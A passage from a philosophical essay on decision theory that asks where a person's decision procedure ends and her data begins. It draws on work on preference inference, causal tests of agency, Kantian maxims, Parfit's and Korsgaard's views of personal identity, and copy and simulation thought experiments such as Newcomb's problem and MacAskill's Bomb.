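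A version of Hanson's objection also arises in the mathematics. If we allow a universal machine as the program part, we can move everything else into the data, as in the interpreter version of Ruth's rule. Vitányi proves that every string then has a sophistication of zero, give or take a constant. He avoids this by allowing only *total* programs, which finish with an answer whatever input they receive. A universal machine isn't total, because some of the programs it might receive run forever. Under this restriction, some strings are highly sophisticated, and three quite different definitions of the regular part give nearly the same amount of it.

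This fix does little for people, though. Consider an interpreter that stops after 10¹⁰⁰ steps and prints 0 if it hasn't finished. It is total and has a short description, yet it could run any rule that a human brain could carry out in a lifetime. So we can move Ruth's whole rule back into the data with only a few extra bits. The theory also can't determine whether her threshold belongs in the program or the data, because it fixes lengths only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and "0.3" takes just a few bits to write. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) adds that Koppel's definition may be unstable, though a more robust variant exists, and that no program can compute sophistication exactly.

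### Separating reasoning from aims

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's aims as data and her way of reasoning as the program. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer this division from her behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. He tries to split her behaviour into a *reward function*, which scores each act in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour.

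The trouble is that, with a suitable planner, any aims fit any behaviour. Here are five accounts of Ruth:

| What Ruth wants | How she reasons |
|---|---|
| To stay dry, and not to carry things needlessly | She picks the best option |
| To get soaked, and to carry things needlessly | She picks the worst option |
| Nothing | She takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.3, whatever her aims |
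| To do exactly what she does | She picks the best option |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She picks the worst option |

They all give the same behaviour on every possible morning. Most people would want to choose the first because it is the simplest sensible account, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favour it. From any account that fits, we can compute Ruth's behaviour, and from her behaviour we can build any of the last three accounts with a few more instructions. Those three are therefore always close to the simplest accounts there are. The second account is just the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Somebody could rig one in which the sensible account is the single symbol 0.)

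Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is much more complex than the last three. A full account of a real person's aims and mistakes would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Their observer sees only behaviour, so looking inside Ruth's brain might help. If one part of it registered how much she minds the rain, and changing that part changed her threshold, the third account would look wrong. The second would be harder to exclude, because we would still have to decide whether a strong signal in that part stood for something good or something bad. Stoica's box raised a similar problem, since its wiring didn't determine which position of the switch meant "true".

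People often agree about what someone wants and where she has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and present their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Their argument gives Hanson's demand a good deal of support. The assumptions may be very modest, though. Hardly anyone would dispute that Ruth dislikes being soaked, and a friend who believed the second account would try to please her by soaking her.

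### Would it act differently if its acts had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test in *Discovering Agents*. An agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently and it could learn of the change. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, 0.3. When an experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse find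 out, the mouse starts going left. The experimenter can also test whether the cheese is a goal or merely a means to one. If the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is when getting it has no further effects, the cheese is a goal.

The test distinguishes Ruth's carrying an umbrella from her knee jerk. If she learned that umbrellas had begun to attract lightning, she would leave hers at home, but her leg would still kick no matter what kicking led to. The test also suits decision theory better than description length does, because it covers what she would do in circumstances that never arise.

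But we still have to decide how much to include in the system we test. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, Paul takes an umbrella every Monday whatever the forecast, but he might drop the habit if he heard about the lightning. In that case, Paul passes the test even if his Monday routine doesn't.

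The test doesn't avoid normative assumptions either, because its proofs assume that agents choose well, given their goals. A mouse that hated cheese and always picked the option it considered worst would move exactly like the ordinary mouse. The method also assigns all decisions to one agent when a human and a robot share a single goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error they hope to correct. It would likewise treat neighbours like Ruth and Ines as one agent if they wanted exactly the same things, even if one of them misread the rules of the game and defected.

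Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out Ruth's decision but includes whether the umbrella leaves the house, the method will label the umbrella's movement a decision. They advise using variables that the modeller knows how to measure and change, and ensuring that no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another. A model of Ruth would break this last condition if it included both the output of her two-input rule and the output of the same rule with the threshold built in, as if either could vary alone, because it would count one thing twice.

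### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame. They give four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting one's actions to pursue it. They argue that applying each condition requires a prior commitment. They illustrate this for the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where we may count the stick as part of the person or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Their argument about the source of actions relies on the point about variables in *Discovering Agents*. As for goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing observers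 that it is a rock.

Their argument about adapting applies to Ruth, because whether she adapts depends on what sort of change we count. She adapts to the forecast in that she takes her umbrella at 0.6 and leaves it at 0.2. But the same forecast always gets the same response, so her rule never changes, and in that sense she doesn't adapt.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but they don't formally prove it. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one might be better because it explains or predicts more. By that standard, attributing a goal to the rock is worthless, because we learn nothing new about the rock from it. Dependence on a frame also doesn't always lead to disagreement. A train passenger and someone on the platform give a suitcase different speeds, but they can convert one speed into the other, and they agree about whether the suitcase will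 hit the door. Yudkowsky hoped for something similar when he said that different descriptions of a calculator should lead to compatible conclusions. A decision theorist should worry about frames only when they lead Ruth to different conclusions about what Ines will do.

### Expecting 3 and getting 0

Could Ruth simply choose the division under which her prospects look best? In the prisoner's dilemma, she expects 3 if she assumes that she is settling both players' choices with a single output. If she assumes that she settles only her own, and thinks Ines will defect, she expects 1. So she would choose the first assumption and cooperate. But if Ines defects independently, Ruth gets 0:

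| | Ines's choice is tied to Ruth's | Ines defects independently |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth assumes a shared program, cooperates and expects 3 | She gets 3 | She gets 0 |
| Ruth assumes separate programs, defects and expects 1 | She gets 1 | She gets 1 |

This is wishful thinking. If it were allowed, she could just as well expect 5 instead of 3, by treating all four pairs of choices as her options. A division affects what she believes about Ines, and the advantages of a belief are not evidence that it is true.

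Requiring that people who act on a division get what they expect rules out the top right-hand cell but not the bottom left-hand one. There Ruth expects 1 and gets 1 every time, and never discovers that she could have had 3 by cooperating. To avoid this mistake, she has to be right about the option she doesn't take as well as the one she does.

Ruth can't always find this out by experiment. Suppose Ines is an exact copy of her, and each privately tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, to see whether their choices match. They will match about half the time, as two strangers' would. If both had thought the problem through in the ordinary way, their choices would have matched every time, but the coin toss replaced the procedure Ruth wanted to learn about.

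The best division, then, would be the one that gives Ruth the best results when she acts on it. This standard is reasonable, but to apply it she has to know how strongly Ines's choice is tied to hers. Once she knows that, she can use the threshold for cooperating with a near-copy and doesn't need a division.

### Kant's maxims

A similar problem arises in Kant's ethics. Under his formula of universal law, a person should act only on a maxim (roughly, the principle on which she acts) that she could at the same time will to be a law for everyone. In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan when he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't get his loan, so he can't will his maxim as a law.

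But one act fits many maxims. If the man's maxim is that anybody with his name who needs fifty pounds on the first Tuesday in March will make a false promise, he can will it for everyone without inconvenience, because he has built so many details into the rule that it covers only him, as in Hanson's second extreme. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She directed this objection at utilitarian rules too. O'Neill (2004) points out in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* that the objection would affect nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian ones that Anscombe's followers prefer.

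Decision theory faces the same worry about descriptions. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill recalls attending a seminar on rational choice in the late 1960s with Robert Nozick, who was about to publish Newcomb's problem. She came to think that the worry applied to the theory's assumption of a complete list of a person's options, and turned to Kant instead.

Her solution is to use the description in the maxim the person actually acts on. The borrower's name and the date play no part in why he lies, so he can't add them to his maxim to make it pass the test. This fits the view of Korsgaard, another Kantian, that the formula tests whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient. Her solution also suggests a constraint on programs. If the man would have lied under another name or on another date, neither detail belongs in his procedure. This constraint rules out many of Hanson's narrow divisions,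 for much the same reason that the causal test excludes the rock.

The solution works less well when someone overlooks what she is doing. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply and kills the people in a house. If he thinks only about earning his wages at the pump, his maxim leaves out the poison. Barbara Herman suggests that people learn "rules of moral salience" as children, which alert them to such features before they apply Kant's test. O'Neill doubts that this solves the problem. She asks how much is left for the categorical imperative to do if the rules of salience identify what matters. The same question arises for logical decision theories whenever someone supplies the division, or the graph of what depends on what, from outside.

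Even a perfect account of Ruth's maxim wouldn't predict what other people will do, because Kant's test concerns what she could will everyone to do. A Kantian who cooperates with Ines and gets 0 may have nothing to regret. But if Ruth cooperated because she expected 3, she was wrong about Ines, and a better description of her own reasons wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

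## Is a person the same thing as their decision procedure?

Ruth can be wrong about Ines because Ines is a different person. When Ruth faces an exact copy of herself, it is less clear that the game has a second person in it. Hanson wanted a normative theory of identity, and part of that topic came up in an exchange between the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory (FDT). They disagreed about what "I" refers to when the same procedure runs in two places.

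### Two whiteboards, light-years apart

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote an essay about whether people can control things they don't causally affect. In his main example, a deterministic AI system plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself, and both receive the same inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in their rooms. Carlsmith thinks defecting would be crazy, and he uses the whiteboards to explain why.

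Suppose Ruth is as deterministic as that system, and her copy is in an identical room light-years away. If she wants certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, she only has to write them on her own. If someone offered her ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, she would fail, because any trick that occurred to her would also occur to the copy. If she writes a greeting "from your copy", her own board now shows a greeting from her copy. Carlsmith concludes that she has sent a message, received one and written to herself.

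He thinks Ruth decides what the copy will turn out to have done, though she can't change what it does in the way she could replace the milk in her fridge with juice. He argues that in a deterministic world nobody changes the future in that way either, and we still say that people control what they do tomorrow.

Carlsmith finds this kind of control extremely weird, and he points out that it feels strongest when Ruth can do anything, for any reason, and the copy still matches. A small copying error, or giving her a blue hat and the copy a red one, might make their doodles differ. But they would probably still press the same button when real money was at stake, and he thinks this is reason enough to cooperate.

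### A person wrapped around a procedure

In notes on the essay published in 2022, Soares blames the weirdness on the assumption that "you" refers to a single body. If two exact copies see the same things, both are Ruth, and no further fact makes one of them the real one. He compares this to a quantum coin toss, on the view that both results occur and the person who looks at the coin splits in two. Before Ruth looks, it makes no sense to ask whether she is the woman who will see heads or the one who will see tails. Similarly, the two copies become different people only when they start to see different things. He writes, "You are the pattern, not the meat." On this view it isn't surprising that both arms move, because Ruth is in both places. Soares presents this as a guess, though one of his more confident ones.

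Soares also claims that the procedure that decides a simple problem is much smaller than a whole mind, and that many more creatures share it. This claim matters more to living people, who don't have exact copies. He imagines a predictor who couldn't predict what Ruth would draw but can easily tell that she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has worked through only the small part of Ruth that determines that choice. Soares thinks this procedure controls the prediction, and that Ruth is a larger thing that contains it.

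He explains this with two calculators. Someone uses one to check whether 7 divides 1331 and places a bet based on the answer. Later, somebody else uses the other to find out whether 1331 is prime, which involves checking 7. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation was responsible for the bet, even though it contains the shorter one.

Carlsmith replied that this would still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his full self. If a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran his procedure, he would feel he was controlling something else. Soares asked whether he would feel the same about a man across the room. Suppose the two of them play a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Both recognise the game, do the same calculation and reach the same answer. Soares says that the calculation determines what both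 players do, and that neither controls the other. If each instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would not match, because each man's drawing would depend on details about him that the other lacks.

Carlsmith could still imagine feeling that he controlled the other hunter, but he expected that he and Soares would soon be arguing about the best way to talk. He found Soares's way of talking coherent and wasn't strongly attached to his own.

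The disagreement is partly verbal, but the two examples help show where a program ends. Nearly everything about Ruth could affect a drawing, while much less of her affects the hunt, though how much less is uncertain. Suppose a hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 if he hunts it alone, and 3 for a hare whatever the other man does. Hunting the stag is then worthwhile only if he thinks the other man is more than 75% likely to join him. His estimate depends on how trusting he is, which is as much a part of his character as his sense of humour. The "bit of reasoning about the other player" that Soares mentions may therefore involve far more of the person than the arithmetic does.

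Soares accepts that the procedure is larger in some people than in others. When Carlsmith asked whether he didn't control the procedure's output, Soares answered that the procedure controls his. He settled on a logical decision theory long ago, and he can't change its output to taking two boxes. But if someone is still wavering between theories, her choice may depend on her temperament and on the arguments she has just heard, so Soares would hardly object to treating "she" and "her procedure" as the same thing. It seems to follow that the more of herself Ruth puts into a choice, the fewer people there are whose choices are tied to hers.

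*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a method that avoids asking who the person is. Ruth starts with the recommendation of causal decision theory (CDT). She then looks for anything in the world whose responses match hers, allowing for differences in how inputs and outputs are labelled. For each match, she works out which response would be best if both gave it, taking into account how likely the match is to be real. She departs from CDT only if she expects a better result from doing so. A match can be very narrow. Two negotiators from the same culture may react alike to a low offer and to nothing else. Even with an exact copy, Ruth needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect. The paper acknowledges that useful matches may be extremely hard to find, and someone who finds none follows CDT.

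### Psychological connections

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit reached conclusions about copies that resemble Soares's. He imagined a machine that records the exact state of a person's body on Earth, destroys the body and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. In a later version the scanner leaves the original alive, so there are two people with the same memories. They can't both be identical to the person who entered the scanner, since they aren't identical to each other. But each is related to that person in nearly every way that anyone is related to the person they were the day before. Parfit concluded that these relations, rather than identity, are what matter in survival.

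The relations are psychological. Ruth remembers things she did last week, carries out intentions she formed then, and still has most of the same beliefs and desires. Parfit calls these direct links connectedness, which comes in degrees. Ruth has many links to herself yesterday, fewer to herself ten years ago, and perhaps very few to herself at six. Overlapping chains of strong connections still join her to the six-year-old, and Parfit calls these chains continuity.

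If we used connectedness to decide where Ruth's program ends, the program would have no sharp boundary and would include her memories, which Dai treats as input. More importantly, connectedness is a poor guide to whose choices match hers. At eighty, Ruth may remember little of this year and still approach Newcomb's problem exactly as she does now. An alien who reasons as she does would make the same choices without any psychological connection to her. And two fresh copies of a person who choose by tossing coins may well disagree, although both are as closely connected to the original as anyone could be.

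Parfit's view is more directly relevant to what Ruth has reason to want. He thought it could be reasonable for someone to care less about her distant future because fewer connections link her to the person who will live it. Caring less would change the utilities Ruth assigns to outcomes without changing any prediction about what other people will do.

### Unity through action

Korsgaard answered Parfit in 1989 by starting from the need to act. Ruth has one body, which can't go two ways at once. If the two halves of her brain sent her limbs conflicting orders, neither would achieve anything, so they would have to agree. Acting also takes time, so Ruth can't choose a career, or even a diet, without treating the woman who will carry it through as herself. And when her desires conflict, she has to think of herself as something that chooses among them, on a principle she regards as her own. For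 Korsgaard, the unity of a person is therefore practical, and a person partly creates it by deciding.

Applied to Hanson's objection, which Korsgaard was not discussing, her account suggests that the program consists of the principles on which Ruth chooses, and that her cravings are data until she accepts them as reasons. It also suggests that an exact copy of Ruth is a separate agent, because the copy has its own body and Ruth can move hers without its agreement. The account is weakest when applied to Ruth's future self. At nine in the evening, Ruth may sincerely treat the woman at the fridge at midnight as herself, and that woman may still eat the cake.

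In her 1998 book on the subject, Carol Rovane argues that a person is made by a commitment to overall rational unity. This means resolving contradictions within one set of beliefs, ranking one set of preferences, and acting on the result. A person therefore need not coincide with one human body. Most human beings make this commitment individually, but a group might make it together, and a single human being might contain two persons who don't make it with each other.

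On Rovane's view, the program could extend over two bodies. Suppose Ruth and Ines pool everything they know about their prisoner's dilemma, deliberate as one and both act on the conclusion. The pair is then making the choice, and it can choose any of the four combinations. If it gives each woman's payoff equal weight, 3 each is better than 5 for one and 0 for the other, so they cooperate. But both women have to commit to this, so Ruth can't include Ines just by deciding to identify with her.

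### One scoop or two

Which account of identity we accept matters most when a selfish person is copied. In an example a Less Wrong contributor gave in 2026, an experimenter asks one of the two copies to choose between having one scoop of ice cream and letting the other copy have two.

Suppose Ruth knows in advance that this will happen, and that a coin toss will decide which copy the experimenter asks. She thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either copy. If the copy who is asked takes the single scoop, Ruth can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 scoops. If that copy gives the ice cream away, she can expect 0.5 × 2 = 1 scoop. So before the copying, she wants whichever copy is asked to give the ice cream away, and she would bind herself to do so if she could. Once she wakes up and hears the question, she knows which copy she is. If she cares only about that copy, she now prefers to take the single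 scoop, because giving the ice cream away would leave her with none.

| Who is counting, and what counts | Take one scoop | Give the other copy two |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth before copying, with an even chance of being either copy | 0.5 | 1 |
| The copy who gets the question, counting only her own scoops | 1 | 0 |
| The copy who gets the question, counting both copies' scoops | 1 | 2 |
| Either copy, if both get the question and their choices match, counting only her own scoops | 1 | 2 |

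Sharing a program matters only in the last row, where each copy receives two scoops if both are generous and one if neither is. A follower of FDT therefore gives hers away even if she is entirely selfish. In the other rows only one copy chooses, so there is no second choice to match hers. The second and third rows describe the same two brains, and the advice differs because of whose ice cream counts.

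Soares's view of "you" doesn't resolve the conflict. By the time the experimenter asks, the copies have had different experiences, so on his account they are two people. On Parfit's view, both copies are equally well connected to the Ruth who went to sleep, which makes the selfish answer look less compelling. But it doesn't follow that either must care about the other.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) attributes these theories' puzzling recommendations to a consideration outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. This fits the ice cream case well. The copy would give away the two scoops because the earlier Ruth would have wanted her to. But a selfish copy can reply that the earlier Ruth made no binding promise and will never eat any of the ice cream.

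Updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't allow that reply. In a discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter explains that UDT assigns utilities to complete histories of the world. Such a history can specify that the woman in the left-hand room eats one scoop, but not which woman is me. Ordinary selfishness depends on that information, because a selfish person wants ice cream for herself, whichever woman she turns out to be. The commenter concludes that UDT in effect makes people altruistic towards their copies, and regards this as a problem for humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values.

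Another participant suggested that the selfish copy could avoid this problem if, after hearing the question, she adopted a utility function that counts only people in her situation and followed UDT from then on. The commenter agreed that she could, but thought she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, because she would care about anyone who fitted a description.

The pointer also poses a problem for the division into program and data. If the two rooms look alike, the copies' brains contain the same instructions and the same stored information, including the thought "I want the ice cream". Yet one copy's wish comes true if the woman on the left eats it, and the other's if the woman on the right does. No way of dividing their brains into program and data would reveal this difference, which depends on where each brain is.

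### Could the chooser be the simulation?

The same kind of selfishness matters when a predictor works by simulating the person. Some people have argued that the simulation lets a follower of CDT take one box in Newcomb's problem. If Ruth can't tell whether she is real or simulated, there is an even chance that her choice will *cause* the predictor to fill the box.

Carlsmith shows that this depends on whom she cares about. Suppose Ruth is 99% confident that each version takes one box, and the simulation ends without any reward as soon as it has chosen. Her expected values under CDT are:

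| Ruth cares about | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The real woman, whichever she herself is | $995,005 | $495,505 |
| Only whichever of the two she is | $495,000 | $495,500 |

In the second row, money for the real woman is worth nothing to Ruth if she is the simulation. Only the case where she is real matters, and in that case taking two boxes gets her $1,000 more, which at even odds is worth $500 in expectation. Carlsmith doesn't think this kind of uncertainty explains why people should take one box. He would cooperate with a sufficiently similar copy even if he knew which of the two he was, and a predictor may not need to run a simulation.

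The argument came up again in 2026 in a dispute over MacAskill's Bomb case. Ruth sees two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends Left because, if Ruth's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects to this recommendation. One reply is that Ruth may *be* the simulation, in which case taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real Ruth's Left box and saves her $100.

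This reply works only if the simulation also sees a bomb. The commenter who discussed selfish values noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. A woman who sees a bomb then knows that she is real and that the predictor has made a mistake, so she should take Right, including under UDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the prediction is about what Ruth would do if she saw a bomb in Left.

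The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the reply for two reasons. First, its author knows that he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't, so he knows he isn't the simulation. Second, he argues that decision theory usually assumes self-interest, so if he were the simulation, he would care about what happened to the simulation, not to a man in the real world.

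The contributor with the ice cream example answered that if Ruth can tell she is conscious and the simulation isn't, that difference affects how she decides, so the simulation is a bad guide to what she will do. This is right if she acts on the difference. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes someone who can reliably detect simulations and defeats the predictor by taking one box in a simulation and both in reality. But a simulation that reproduces all of Ruth's reasoning will also include the step "I am conscious, so I am real", whether or not it is true, so her procedure will give the same output as the simulation even if Ruth knows she is real.

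The contributor denied being selfish in this way and said that in a simulation they would want the version outside to be happy. They added that personal identity is not well defined if materialism is true, and that every decision rule becomes somewhat incoherent when it has to serve this kind of selfishness. That goes too far, because the selfish copy with the ice cream has a clear preference after the copying, even though it conflicts with what she wanted before.

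Even if Ruth cares about the real woman, the reply doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose she is sure that she takes Right. Then the simulation and the real woman both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either, and taking Left would be a terrible risk to save $100. Suppose instead she is sure that she takes Left. Then the real woman almost always finds Left empty, so anyone who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left is almost perfectly safe. Each belief supports the choice that goes with it. Under FDT, Ruth chooses between Left and Right by comparing whole policies. Taking Right costs $100 nearly every time, while taking Left costs nothing and does no harm except in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs.

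Suppose Ruth cares only about herself, whether she is the real Ruth or the simulation, and judges her act by what it causes. She will then take Right whichever one she believes she is, because taking Left would gain her nothing if she is the simulation and would burn her if she is real. The claim that she might be the simulation therefore helps defend FDT only to people who already care about the other version of themselves.

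### What identity adds

Carlsmith identifies with his full self, but he decides whether to cooperate with a copy by looking at how closely their choices are linked. In one of his examples, the authorities alter the copy's values, so that he wants to create a flourishing utopia and the copy wants to make paperclips. He no longer doubts which of the two he is, but he should still cooperate if their choices are linked closely enough and both gain enough from cooperation. If identity determined the program, only an exact copy of him would run his program. That would be wrong in the stag hunt, where two men who differ in most ways may still reach the same answer by the same reasoning.

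The program doesn't determine identity either, since a squid-like creature that takes one box for Carlsmith's reasons isn't Carlsmith. Soares comes closest to saying that it does. He thinks every instance of a whole mind is the same person, but he doesn't say this about the smaller procedure.

Who a person is and which program she runs are mostly separate questions. Ruth needs to know whose choices would be different if hers were, and in FDT that information belongs in the graph of what depends on what. If she is self-interested, she also needs to know whose ice cream to count, and that belongs in her utilities. Identity can still affect the graph indirectly, for example when Ruth's sense of who she is influences her choice, or when she and Ines actually start to deliberate as one.

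Hanson's demand is therefore too strong if it means that a person needs a theory of who she is before she can work out what depends on her choice. It has more force against UDT, which doesn't accept every aim a person might have and excludes a kind of self-interest that seems common. Anyone who tells the copy to give away the two scoops has to explain why she should still count the other woman's ice cream. She counted it the night before, when she might wake up as either of them.
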